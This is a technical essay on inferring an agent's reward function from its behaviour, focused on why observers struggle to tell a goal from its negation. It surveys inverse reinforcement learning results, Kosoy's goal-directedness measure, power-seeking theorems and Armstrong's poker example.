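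Observing the agent in another environment also removes the shaping ambiguity. Rawat and Rust report that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can identify the reward function up to a constant. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments, as a robotics laboratory could by changing the weight or friction of the objects an operator handles. Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments, then requests demonstrations where they are expected to be most informative. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward function that transferred equally well.

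They assume the expert is noisily optimal with a known, positive β. This assumption determines the sign of the reward, since negating both the reward and β would give the same demonstrations in every environment the algorithm could choose. They extend the guarantee to experts who break the assumption, but the added error is proportional to how far the expert falls short, so the guarantee is little help with an expert who does almost as badly as possible.

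### An agent that confuses the doors

An ordinary false belief can produce the same behaviour as a negative β. An agent with the reward function −R wants B, but if it has the doors mixed up, it takes A every time.

An observer who assumes that β = 1 and that the agent's beliefs are true reaches odds of 485 million to 1 for R after ten rounds, and about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 1 after twenty. R has the wrong sign, and the observer becomes more confident in it with each round.

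At first, the observer has no reason to doubt the fit, since an agent with β = 1 takes A ten times in a row 28% of the time. After a hundred A's, the observer would notice that β = 1 predicts too many mistakes. Raising β is the natural correction, but it makes the observer more confident in the wrong sign.

If an observer allows for confusion from the start, the odds are limited, as they are when error rates are uncertain. If confusion has a prior probability of one in a thousand, odds that start even between R and −R level off at 999 to 1 for R. The observer could estimate the probability of confusion better by knowing whether the doors have labels or whether the agent sees what it has won.

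Economists call the assumption that rules out such confusion "rational expectations". Under this assumption, which Rawat and Rust describe as strong, the agent's beliefs about what follows each action match the real probabilities. Similarly, in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) call an AI system "grounded" in an environment if it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions there. They think it may be reasonable to assume this of a system trained by reinforcement learning in that environment.

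An agent whose beliefs are grounded in one environment may still have false beliefs in the next. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each affects patients' health and blood pressure. It then has to treat some patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. They construct two internal models that agree on everything observed so far. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer who knows the AI's goal therefore still can't predict which treatment it will choose. If the observer had to infer the goal from that choice, either treatment would be consistent with trying to help the patients.

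*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* describes a less artificial case, in which a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. Noisy rationality alone cannot exclude the reverse, that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. An observer who instead attributes the missed deadline to short-sightedness might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. A helper acting on that conclusion could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

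If the reward is known, an observer can instead infer the agent's beliefs from its behavior. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that inferred what servers believe about their chances from where they aim. This worked because the researchers could safely assume that the players wanted to win. Similarly, an observer who already knew that the agent wanted B would learn from ten A's that it had the doors confused.

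### Early experiments with biased agents

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* trained a neural network to learn the planners of simulated agents. The agents moved around a grid of good and bad squares and sometimes slipped sideways. A short-sighted agent never noticed distant rewards. An overconfident one walked close to bad squares because it underestimated the risk of slipping. One kind of impatient agent stopped at a small reward on its way to a large one, while another foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route around it.

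The researchers assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar grids, so that the network could combine evidence from many of them. They pointed out that this assumption does not determine the sign of the reward, since the network could still model an optimal agent as minimising −R.

They tried two remedies. One was to assume that the agent is close to optimal and pull the learned planner towards optimal planning, which keeps β positive. The other was to have the network learn the planner on some grids with known rewards, then hold that planner fixed while searching for rewards that would explain behaviour in the remaining grids. The known rewards determine the sign of β, because the agent can be seen to head mostly for good squares. Assuming that the planner is the same in every grid carries that sign over to the others.

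Both remedies suffered from the network's inaccurate planning. Chan and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the observer an exact model of each bias. They simulated biased people in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. The observer had to identify the right reward function among 64 after watching 3, 15 or 30 steps. They scored it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower was better.

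At its best setting, every kind of irrationality except a distorted sense of gains and losses led to better reward inference after 30 steps than full rationality did. The initial expectation was that perfectly rational people's rewards would be the easiest to infer. People who overestimated their chances of a good outcome were the most informative.

A perfectly rational agent always takes door A, whether A is slightly better or far better than door B. An agent with β = 1 takes B 12% of the time if the gap is 2 and 27% of the time if the gap is 1, so how often it makes mistakes shows how strongly it prefers A. Chan and colleagues prove that, in some problems with two actions, noisy choices fully reveal the reward function even though rational choices give no information about it.

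They found a similar effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. An observer who ignored the driving would have a log loss of log 4, or 1.39. Watching a driver that planned seven steps ahead reduced this only to 1.38, because the driver merged in much the same way under all four reward functions. A driver that planned three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake, depending on how much it valued speed. Watching that driver reduced the log loss to 0.69, which is equivalent to narrowing four possibilities to two.

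These gains depended on the observer knowing the bias. When the observer wrongly assumed noisy rationality with β = 10, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. In one grid, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward without noticing a more distant one. The observer inferred that the distant reward could not be much larger.

The confused agent is an extreme case of the same failure. An observer who stays at even odds between R and −R has a log loss of 0.69, while one who assumes β = 1 and sees the agent choose A ten times has a log loss of 20.

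Chan and colleagues were encouraged that an observer who knows the type of bias often does well even with the wrong degree of it. But knowing the type isn't enough to tell the sign of the reward. An observer who knows that the agent is the type that confuses doors still has to know whether it has confused these two. In the experiments, all the simulated people were trying to get more reward, and the observer assumed they were. Their biases affected only how far ahead they looked, what they expected and how they added up rewards.

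### Demonstrators who fall short

More recent work tries to learn from people who are far from optimal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) replace β with a declared limit on how far each demonstrator can fall short of the best possible return. They keep only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within its limit, so each new demonstrator can shrink the set.

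Kim and colleagues use rewards that are non-negative and add up to 1, so at the doors A gives a reward of x and B gives 1 − x. An agent that always takes A falls short of the best possible reward by 1 − 2x if x is below one half, and by nothing otherwise. If the declared limit on this shortfall is 0.1, x can be anything from 0.45 to 1, which excludes a strong preference for B but not a mild one or indifference. From the remaining reward functions, they choose the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random. This selects x = 1.

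The declared limit and the poor baseline serve the same purpose as a positive β. Both would mislead someone observing the confused agent, whose true shortfall is 1 and who does worse than random choice. When the limits are unknown, the paper suggests treating them as adjustable settings, starting loose and gradually tightening them.

In their first experiment, demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each knowing how to use only some of them. The score was the truly optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward function, so 0 was perfect. When each demonstrator knew one different portal, the new method's shortfall fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. A standard method based on exp(βQ), with β = 1 for everyone, improved only from 0.564 to 0.550. When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the shortfall fell from 0.428 to 0.002 with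 the new method and from 0.594 to 0.330 with the standard one.

The second experiment used a small language model to score chains of calls to five arithmetic tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool properly and made dummy calls in place of the others. The experiment tested whether the learned scores were higher for a perfect answer than for one with at most one error. With the new method, they were higher 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the exp(βQ) method and the 50% expected from a model that scores every answer the same.

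That result is a milder version of the confused doors. Of the five demonstrators, four mishandle any given tool. A method that assumes a positive β tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, so it treats their shared errors as preferences. Adding more demonstrators of the same kind would not correct this.

### Agents that are still learning

A demonstrator may also choose badly because it has not yet found out what it likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone trying several film genres before settling on thrillers. Besides the no-regret learner described earlier, the paper considers a noisily rational one. This learner has an estimate of the reward function and chooses with probability proportional to exp(β × estimate). It sees its own reward after every choice, while the observer sees only the choices.

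When there is only one state, the observer counts how often the learner chooses each action, takes the logarithms of the counts, subtracts their average so that the rewards add up to zero, and divides by β. If the learner chooses A nine times and B once, β = 1 gives rewards of +1.10 for A and −1.10 for B. With β = −1, the signs reverse.

The paper proves that if the learner's total error after t steps grows no faster than the square root of t, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster. The observer's average error therefore shrinks towards zero, provided that every action keeps a reasonable chance of being chosen. This result is stronger than the one for the no-regret learner. The theorem requires that β be positive and known, and that the learner's estimate approach the true reward function.

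The second requirement eventually solves the problem of the confused agent. If the agent sees its reward after each round, it will notice that the door it believes is B keeps giving a reward of −1, and it will switch. Its early choices of A then matter less and less as later choices accumulate. An agent that never sees its reward can stay confused indefinitely, and the observer will keep counting its choices of A as evidence that it wants A.

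## Scoring a reward by how well the agent achieves it

The methods so far estimate how likely an agent with a given reward function would be to make the observed choices. An observer can instead ask how hard it would be for another policy to do as well as the agent. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, based a measure of goal-directedness on this idea. If only a few policies, or only very complicated ones, could match the agent's total reward under R, its success is unlikely to be an accident, and R is a good guess at its goal. Under −R, the same agent gets the lowest possible total, so every policy does at least as well.

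### Counting the sequences that do as well

The simplest version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power, which *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes as the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. The second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good.

There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten choices at the doors. Under R, only one of them does as well as ten A's, so the agent's behaviour is worth log₂(1,024), or 10 bits. Under −R, all 1,024 do at least as well, so it is worth 0 bits.

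Kosoy converts such a score into a probability by giving each utility function U a weight proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well as the agent under U).

If R and −R have equally long programs, ten A's make the odds 1,024 to 1 in favour of R, and each further A doubles them. The agent does not have to be perfect:

| A's in ten rounds | Bits under R | Bits under −R | Odds for R over −R |
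|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 9 | 6.54 | 0.001 | 93 to 1 |
| 8 | 4.19 | 0.016 | 18 to 1 |
| 7 | 2.54 | 0.081 | 5.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.68 | Even |

Assuming an error rate below one half gives similar odds. The formula gives more weight to the goals that the agent achieves. It contains no planner, so it can't represent an agent that minimises its reward.

Soto (2022), in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled*, illustrates why the formula also penalises complexity. Alice picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large, varied basket. The goal "pick an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato" fits perfectly, but it is long. "Pick red things" also fits and is much shorter. The same example shows how the formula distinguishes a goal from its negation. "Avoid red things" is about as short as "pick red things", but it gets no credit for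 fit because every other selection from the basket would satisfy it at least as well as Alice's.

### Which random policies to compare with

The 10 bits depend on giving every sequence equal weight. *Measuring Optimization Power* defines the score relative to a measure on the space of possibilities, and a different measure gives a different number of bits.

Equal weights favour contrived utility functions when behaviour is long but follows a simple rule. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits makes a million choices between two options. A utility function that rewards only doing exactly what this program does takes about 1,000 bits to write down. With equal weights, a random policy has a one in 2^1,000,000 chance of doing as well, so this function scores a million bits minus about a thousand for its length. It would outscore almost any sensible goal that the program achieves imperfectly.

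The article *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which develops Kosoy's theory of agents as computations, therefore recommends drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior. Under this prior, the program above has a weight of roughly 2^(−1,000). Its contrived utility function gains about a thousand bits and loses about a thousand, so its net score is about zero.

This correction greatly weakens the evidence in the door example, because "always A" is one of the simplest policies. If the simplicity prior gives it a weight of 1/8, ten A's count for 3 bits under R instead of 10, and the odds for R fall from 1,024 to 1 to 8 to 1. A longer run hardly helps, because the program for "always A" stays the same length whether the agent makes ten choices or a thousand. The observer again has only a small, nearly fixed preference, but this time it favours R unless the programming language favours the negation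 of R by 3 bits or more.

### Goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy's main definition replaces the count with a direct comparison of complexities. A utility function U now assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a whole history of actions and observations, so the negation of U is 1 − U, written −U here for short. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g, where g is positive, if there are beliefs ζ and a utility function U such that, for every policy π′,

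if E_ζ[U | π′] ≥ E_ζ[U | π], then K(π′) ≥ D(ζ) + K(U) + g.

Here ζ is the agent's own prior over environments, which is separate from the observer's prior over agents. E_ζ[U | π] is the utility that an agent with those beliefs would expect from following π. D(ζ) is a penalty, in bits, for beliefs that depart from Solomonoff's universal prior. Kosoy uses this penalty to measure how complex the beliefs are and to exclude dogmatic ones, such as a conviction that any deviation from π ends in disaster.

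Every policy that does as well as π must be at least g bits more complex than the goal and beliefs together. A high score means that a short description of the agent's goal and beliefs accounts for behaviour that is hard to produce.

The contrived utility function fails this test. If U rewards only following π, its program must contain π, so K(U) is about K(π). The simplest policy that does as well as π is no more complex than π itself, so subtracting K(U) from its complexity leaves a g of about zero. A reader asked Kosoy whether any policy could still count as maximising some reward, with only a small overhead for the extra code. Kosoy replied that a small overhead isn't good enough, because the goal has to be much shorter than the policy.

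The same reasoning shows that "always A" cannot score well for any utility function, because its g can never exceed its own complexity, which is a few bits. By Kosoy's measure, the agent at the doors is therefore too simple to have a goal, so we can't conclude from the measure that it wants A. Kosoy says there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock, which is an even simpler case.

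### Why the negation fails

The definition separates U from −U by a wide margin when the agent does something difficult. Suppose an agent plays a complicated game as well as anyone can. Its goal and beliefs take 300 bits to describe, and the simplest policy that plays equally well takes 5,000 bits. The agent's intelligence for this goal is 4,700 bits.

If we replace U with −U and keep the beliefs, the agent's result becomes the worst possible, so every policy does at least as well, including one that repeats a single move forever. If that policy takes 5 bits, g is at most 5 − 300 = −295, and −U fails the test. This also works for an imperfect agent if some very simple policy does worse than it under U, because that policy then does better than the agent under −U.

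The gap here is 4,995 bits, and it grows with the difficulty of the game. Armstrong and Mindermann's bound of c bits does not apply because it concerns only the length of an explanation, while Kosoy's measure also depends on how well the agent does. The choice of reference machine matters little for the same reason. Kosoy notes that changing the machine changes g by at most a fixed number of bits, but can reverse rankings by Legg-Hutter intelligence.

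The extra information comes from the direction of one inequality. Kosoy compares π with the policies that do at least as well. A reversed definition would compare π with the policies that do at least as badly, and then −U would score about 4,700 and U would fail. Nothing in the agent's behaviour favours Kosoy's definition. The reason to prefer it is a belief that complicated behaviour usually comes from agents that get what they want.

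### The unbounded and bounded versions

With K as Kolmogorov complexity, g can be large if the beliefs ζ are close to the universal prior. Kosoy first concluded that the definition must also account for the computing resources a policy needs, because "the best policy for U and ζ" is a short description of a policy that does as well as any, which suggests that no policy needs to be much longer than U and ζ. Kosoy then noticed that the universal prior makes this change unnecessary, since it is uncomputable and so the short description is not a program that anyone could run. If no computable policy can match π, then g is infinite and π is "perfectly goal-directed". No real agent can be perfectly goal-directed, because the g of any computable policy is limited by the length of its program.

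A reader of a 2023 restatement of the theory pointed out that explicit optimisers are still short programs. A program can approximate the ideal policy using only U, a general search routine and a number n that sets how far the search goes. Some very large numbers have very short descriptions, so n can be large enough for excellent performance while adding only a few bits. An agent that pursued U with great power would then have an intelligence not much greater than the length of the search routine.

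Kosoy accepted this and said it was why the unbounded version is only a toy model. The bounded version replaces K with a measure C that combines five quantities: the length of the program, the time and memory needed to run the policy, and the time and memory needed to prepare it. Times enter as logarithms, so searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much to C as storing n bits. If the logarithm of time has the same weight as program length, a search of 2^1,000 steps would add about 1,000 bits to C, and the reader's short optimiser would no longer have a low C.

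In the bounded version, winning at chess is a natural example of a high-scoring goal. The rules are short and the winner is easy to check, but playing well takes either a long search or a large store of learned patterns. Here too, negating the goal removes the difficulty, since losing to a player who is trying to win takes little skill. Losing to an opponent who is also trying to lose would be hard, so the difficulty depends on the environment as well as the goal.

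### Whether an intelligent agent has only one goal

Ruling out −U still leaves many other possible goals. Kosoy conjectured that intelligent agents have well-defined beliefs and utility functions, and presented this as opposing Armstrong's thesis that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences.

The formal claim is that, for a goal U, beliefs ζ and a small tolerance ε, there is a threshold g with the following property. If a policy has intelligence of at least g for both (U, ζ) and another pair of goal and beliefs, then the best policy for the other pair is within ε of the best for U, as judged by U and ζ. A helper that inferred the wrong pair would therefore lose almost nothing by acting on it.

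One reader objected that this would not show that U can be inferred, because two different utility functions can have the same best policy. The reader added that the impossibility was a basic result in economics and decision theory, well known before Armstrong. Kosoy answered that the aim is to produce behaviour that serves the unknown U, which may not require finding U. If the observed agent is already optimal, copying it is enough. The more useful case is one where the agent does the best it can with limited computing power and a helper pursues the same goal with more.

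In the same reply, Kosoy said that the formal statement was probably false, though some other version might be true. The narrower conjecture in the 2023 restatement is that if a policy is optimal for two computable utility functions under the same fixed beliefs, then near any given history, one function must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

This conjecture failed too. If a utility function is changed to zero after some action that the best policy never takes, that policy is still the best for the altered function, but the two functions are no longer equivalent in the part that changed. After a reader raised this problem, Kosoy called the conjecture as stated "obviously false" and suggested possible repairs. Another reader then constructed a pair of utility functions that appeared to be a counterexample to a repaired version. The policy in that example always takes the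 same action, so it isn't intelligent by Kosoy's measure, and the reader could not find an example with an intelligent policy.

None of these counterexamples reverses the sign. If beliefs are fixed, a policy that is best for both U and −U has both the highest and the lowest possible expected utility under U, so every policy must do equally well. The failures concern how much an agent would value things it never does. They could still mislead a helper, because the helper might have options that the agent lacked.

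### Reversing beliefs and goals together

The sign of the reward is harder to determine when the observer must also infer the agent's beliefs. Suppose door A shows a green light when opened and door B a red one, and the agent must name its ten doors before any of them opens. An agent will name A if it likes green and expects green behind A, or if it likes red and expects red there. The second explanation swaps the colours in both the reward and the beliefs, which takes only a few extra bits of code. Kosoy's measure can therefore separate the two explanations by only a few bits, as a program-length prior does with a planner-reward pair and its negation.

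Kosoy notes that some joint changes to an agent's beliefs and utility leave its decision problem equivalent, and suggests trying to recover only the product of the two. The product is enough to predict the agent. Kosoy's conjecture would also be satisfied here, because naming A is the best policy under either explanation. But a helper that adopted the goal "red" and used its own, correct beliefs would open B.

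As with the agent that confuses the doors, the ambiguity fades if the agent sees each result before choosing again and learns from it.

### A measure that allows negative rationality

The measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, ignores the sign because of the policies with which they compare the agent.

For each level of expected utility that any policy could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. This lets them describe an agent of any competence without assuming anything else about it. In a Markov decision process, these policies turn out to be the noisily rational ones, with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ). The attainable levels run from the best possible down to the worst, so β runs from plus infinity to minus infinity. The definition explicitly includes both ends. The score is then

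max over β of E_π[Σ (log π_β(a) − log(1/k))],

where π is the agent's actual policy, the sum runs over its decisions, and k is the number of actions available at each. It measures how much better the best-fitting β predicts the agent's actions than random choice does.

In their example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. If the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, the best fit is β = log 2, and the score is 0.19 out of a maximum of 0.69. If the mouse's supposed goal is to avoid the cheese, the best fit is β = −log 2. The predicted movements are identical, so the score is again 0.19.

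Ten A's at the doors get the highest possible score under R, with β at plus infinity, and the same score under −R, with β at minus infinity. That score is 10 log 2, or 10 bits. A comparison with the other measures shows what each one assumes:

| Measure | Ten A's under R | Ten A's under −R |
|---|---|---|
| Count with equal weights | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| Count with "always A" at weight 1/8 | 3 bits | 0 bits |
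| Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence | Too simple to score well | Too simple to score well |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| The same, with a sign correction | 10 bits | −10 bits |

The optional correction in the last row makes the score negative for an agent that does worse than random choice. It adds no new observation, only the rule that doing better than chance at achieving a reward counts as wanting it.

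When the utility function is unknown, the method searches a class of candidates for the one with the highest score. For the mouse there are in effect three candidates: it wants the cheese, it wants to avoid the cheese, or it doesn't care. The first two always tie, so the search can show that the mouse's behaviour is about the cheese, but not whether the mouse wants it or wants to avoid it.

The measure also handles contrived goals differently from Kosoy's. If the candidates include every possible reward for the agent's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some reward function rewards exactly what it does. An agent that alternated between A and B would also score 10 bits. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering goals that depend only on the results of actions, and note that penalising complex utility functions would also work.

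The evidence is weaker when a goal is easy to reach. In one of their experiments, an agent crossed a small grid to a goal region while avoiding a cliff. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8 when the region grew from one square to three, because more policies would have done well. The count also gives weaker evidence for easy goals. If 900 of the 1,024 sequences satisfied a goal, achieving it would provide less than a fifth of a bit of evidence.

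### Whether gathering resources reveals the sign

An agent may take a long time to reach its goal and spend most of that time acquiring energy, money or influence. These are convergent instrumental goals, which help with almost any final goal. If an observer sees an agent accumulating them effectively, it seems safe to conclude that the agent is competent. The observer might hope that this also shows whether the agent is pursuing a given reward function or its negation.

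Alex Turner's work on power-seeking shows why this score usually does not distinguish a reward function from its negation. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most reward functions, optimal policies favour choices that keep more outcomes within reach. Turner later extended the result to other kinds of agent, including those that are noisily rational and those that minimise reward.

A small case with three outcomes shows how this works. Going left leads to outcome X, and going right lets the agent choose between Y and Z. The outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

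| Worth of X, Y, Z | Maximiser goes | Minimiser goes |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Left | Right |
| 10, 0, 5 | Left | Right |
| 5, 10, 0 | Right | Right |
| 5, 0, 10 | Right | Right |
| 0, 10, 5 | Right | Left |
| 0, 5, 10 | Right | Left |

The maximiser and the minimiser each go right in four of the six cases. If all six orders are equally likely, an observer who sees an agent go right learns nothing about whether it is a maximiser or a minimiser.

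Even an observer who is certain that the agent is a maximiser may learn nothing about the sign. A minimiser of a reward function acts like a maximiser of its negation, so the last column also shows what a maximiser would do if the sign were reversed. In the two middle rows, a maximiser goes right with either sign. Going right distinguishes a reward function from its negation only when X is the best or the worst outcome. With one outcome on the left and 500 on the right, ranked in random order, the probability of that is 2/501. An agent's pursuit of resources therefore reveals less about which option it wants when those resources give it more options.

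In some cases, though, early behaviour does separate a goal from its opposite. An agent that wants to survive will gather resources, and one that wants to die as quickly as possible will not. This still assumes that the agent maximises its reward, because an agent that minimised the reward for dying quickly would also stay alive.

A 2025 proposal uses convergent instrumental goals to define intelligence, on the grounds that scoring agents by a fixed goal is unfair. A machine that makes paperclips superbly would look stupid if judged by its output of staples. Both a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would harness energy on a vast scale, so one can first measure how much energy an agent harnesses. One can then look for ways in which equally intelligent agents differ and see whether those differences resemble final goals.

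This order of work makes sense for comparing agents with different goals, but it leaves the sign of the reward to be determined in the second step. The paperclip and staple maximisers might behave alike for most of the universe's history and differ only in what they finally build. An observer who saw the paperclips would still have to assume that the agent had built what it wanted.

### Agents that fail at part of what they want

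Kosoy's measure, the count of sequences and the sign correction all assume that the agent succeeds at what it wants. Kosoy defends a related assumption, that people have utility functions, against the common objection that humans are too irrational to have them. Kosoy replies that asking whether an AI is good or safe already presupposes people with values who choose according to them. Human utility functions may not be perfectly well defined, but neither is the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers still use. This is a reasonable defence of the idea that people have goals, but it gives less reason to think that they achieve them in any particular part of life.

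Soto expects the preference for simple utility functions to help here, because a goal that includes a person's biases should be more complex than one that leaves them out. Whether it helps depends on how complex the biases are and how much they affect the score. Suppose the agent at the doors wants A throughout but takes B by mistake in the last three rounds. With equal weights, its seven A's score 2.54 bits under R. A reward function that rewards A in the first seven rounds and B in the last three scores the full 10. If describing the exception takes fewer than 7.46 bits, the observer will conclude that the agent's wishes changed in round eight and will get the sign of the reward wrong for the last three rounds.

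Better agents make fewer such mistakes, but they also need less help, as Kosoy acknowledges. The utility function can presumably be inferred exactly only as g becomes very large, and an agent that intelligent is already so close to optimal that a helper could hardly improve on it. For a less intelligent agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out whatever the helper gained by pursuing it more skilfully. Kosoy proposes to solve this by giving the helper an advantage that the agent lacked, such as faster computers or more ways to observe and act.

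## Looking inside the agent, or being told what it wants

An agent's internal workings may contain evidence about what it wants that its choices don't reveal. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker hand in which a player who wants to win and a player who wants to lose make the same move.

### What Alice's program reveals

Alice is playing Bob at Texas Hold'em, where each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. The shared cards are the seven of hearts, the tens of clubs and spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. Alice holds two more kings, so she has three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. He could hold any of 990 pairs, so Alice's chance of winning is 989 in 990 judging by the cards alone, but Bob has been playing very confidently.

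Alice is playing poker against Bob. She can fold, or she can call, in which case they compare hands and the winner takes the money. She calls. She may want the money, or she may want Bob and hope to charm him by letting him win. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

Armstrong and Mindermann write two programs that would produce this call. The first estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Suppose Bob's confidence brings the second estimate down to 0.2:

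| What Alice wants | Her estimate of her chance of winning | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.999, from the cards | Calls |
| Money | 0.2, from Bob's behaviour | Folds |
| Bob | 0.999, from the cards | Folds |
| Bob | 0.2, from Bob's behaviour | Calls |

*Poker example*, Armstrong's original post about the problem, concludes that Alice's behaviour constrains the combination of her beliefs and preferences but neither one separately. The two versions of Alice who call, neither of them a minimiser, have different goals and different beliefs. These differences cancel out, much as they do for the agent that confuses the doors.

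Watching more hands would let us tell the two programs apart. If Bob began to play timidly and the second estimate rose to 0.8, the first program would still call with these cards and the second would fold. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that we could tell what a human Alice wants by watching her in other circumstances, for instance when she knows what Bob holds. They add that anyone who does this is already making a great many normative assumptions, including that Alice is not a minimiser.

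An observer who can read Alice's program can see, without waiting for another hand, which evidence she uses and whether a high or a low estimate makes her call. Armstrong argues in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* that finding out what people want will take this kind of analysis of the algorithms in their brains.

But the observer also has to know what is being estimated. Both programs name the estimate "P_win". Suppose we rename it X, so that the second program calls when X is below one half, and Bob's confidence lowers X. The same code is then consistent with opposite goals. If X is Alice's chance of winning, she takes Bob's confidence seriously and wants to lose, but if X is Bob's chance of winning, she takes his confidence for a bluff and wants to win.

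Armstrong and Mindermann identify this as the old problem of symbol grounding, or how the symbols inside a system relate to what they mean. An observer could record X over many hands and check whether Alice tends to win when it is high. That would identify X as her estimate of her chance of winning, provided her estimates are mostly right. The observer then assumes that Alice mostly believes what is true, instead of assuming that she mostly gets what she wants. This is some progress, because anyone can see who won a hand without knowing what Alice wanted. For a human Alice, the symbols are in the brain, and Armstrong suggests that brain scans could help by showing how the brain handles particular concepts.

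### One circuit, two descriptions

A commenter called Veedrac objected that the difference between a maximiser and a minimiser may not exist inside the agent. Computers usually store a number's sign in a single "sign bit", where 0 means plus and 1 means minus. Veedrac imagined a chess program that searches for the move with the highest reward. If a programmer negates the rewards and makes the program search for the lowest, it plays the same moves as before. If this second program then runs on a machine that reads the sign bit the other way round, its stored bits match those of the first program on an ordinary machine, and the same wires carry the same signals.

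A door-opening circuit can be built the same way. Its memory holds a sign bit of 0 for door A and 1 for door B, and it opens the door whose sign bit is 0.

| | Ordinary machine | Machine with the sign bit swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value of A | +1 | −1 |
| Stored value of B | −1 | +1 |
| The circuit's rule | Open the door with the higher value | Open the door with the lower value |
| Description of the agent | Maximises R | Minimises −R |
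| Door it opens | A | A |

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, make the same point about a simpler device. Their electronic gate has two inputs, and its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. If high means "true", the gate computes AND. If low means "true", it computes OR. With 1 for true and 0 for false, AND returns the smaller of its inputs and OR returns the larger, so the same gate computes a minimum or a maximum depending on the labels. A few functions, such as NOT, are the same under both labellings.

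Fresco and colleagues think some descriptions are better than others. Which voltages go in and come out is a scientific question, and only the labels are open. They advise a scientist who wants to know what one part of a brain computes to look for further evidence, such as the properties of neighbouring structures. In the agent's case, tracing the wires outward would show which door each stored number refers to, but not whether a sign bit of 0 means good or bad.

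Armstrong accepts much of this in his reply, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He holds that an agent's preferences are an interpretation an observer chooses for some purpose. Dennett's intentional stance is for predicting what a system will do, which doesn't depend on the reward's sign. Armstrong's "preference stance" is for finding out what someone wants in order to satisfy it, which requires the helper to choose a sign.

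*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the contrast with a joke theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Nobody has to choose between this theory and Einstein's to make predictions, whereas an AI that serves people has to choose between reward functions. (A commenter pointed out that the choice of theory might matter to someone who cared about angels.)

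A helper at the doors has to open one of them, however it labels the stored bits. It could copy the agent's stored numbers together with the circuit that acts on them, and it would then open A on either machine. This rule avoids the sign-bit objection because it doesn't use the labels plus and minus. But it assumes that the agent's circuit steers towards what the agent wants, which the observer already had to assume.

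Veedrac argued that preferences are more than an interpretation. A temperature scale can give hotter things larger numbers or smaller ones, and neither choice is much simpler, but some things really are hotter than others. Veedrac said that people likewise really do prefer a happy life to one of agony, whatever sign a model gives that preference. Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer would not describe people as having any specific set of preferences.

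Heat flows from hotter things to colder ones, so physicists can tell which end of a temperature scale is hot without relying on the numbers. Veedrac suggested that felt experience could provide a similar test for the sign of a reward function, because misery feels bad and an observer who understood minds well enough would know that it does. If so, someone could discover the sign. But nobody has a theory of minds that would let them do this, and a researcher looking for the brain activity behind misery would probably have to start from what people report and avoid. Veedrac also conceded that it is a mystery why good feelings evolved to accompany the things that creatures seek.

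### Formal accounts of the intentional stance

Work on formalising Dennett's idea supports Armstrong's view that one system allows many interpretations. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) imagine a theorist who knows a system's complete policy and asks which goals and beliefs it could have. An interpretation pairs an environment the system supposedly believes it is in with a success signal that may occur at any step. The theorist may attribute an interpretation to the system if the policy maximises the chance that success occurs at least once.

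One interpretation is that the agent at the doors believes each A has a one-in-two chance of success and B has none. Ten A's then give it a 1,023/1,024 chance of at least one success, and replacing any A with a B lowers that chance. A second interpretation is that the agent wants a prize that is really behind B but believes it is behind A. It again believes its chance of success is 1,023/1,024. A third is that the agent believes a single B would permanently ruin its chances.

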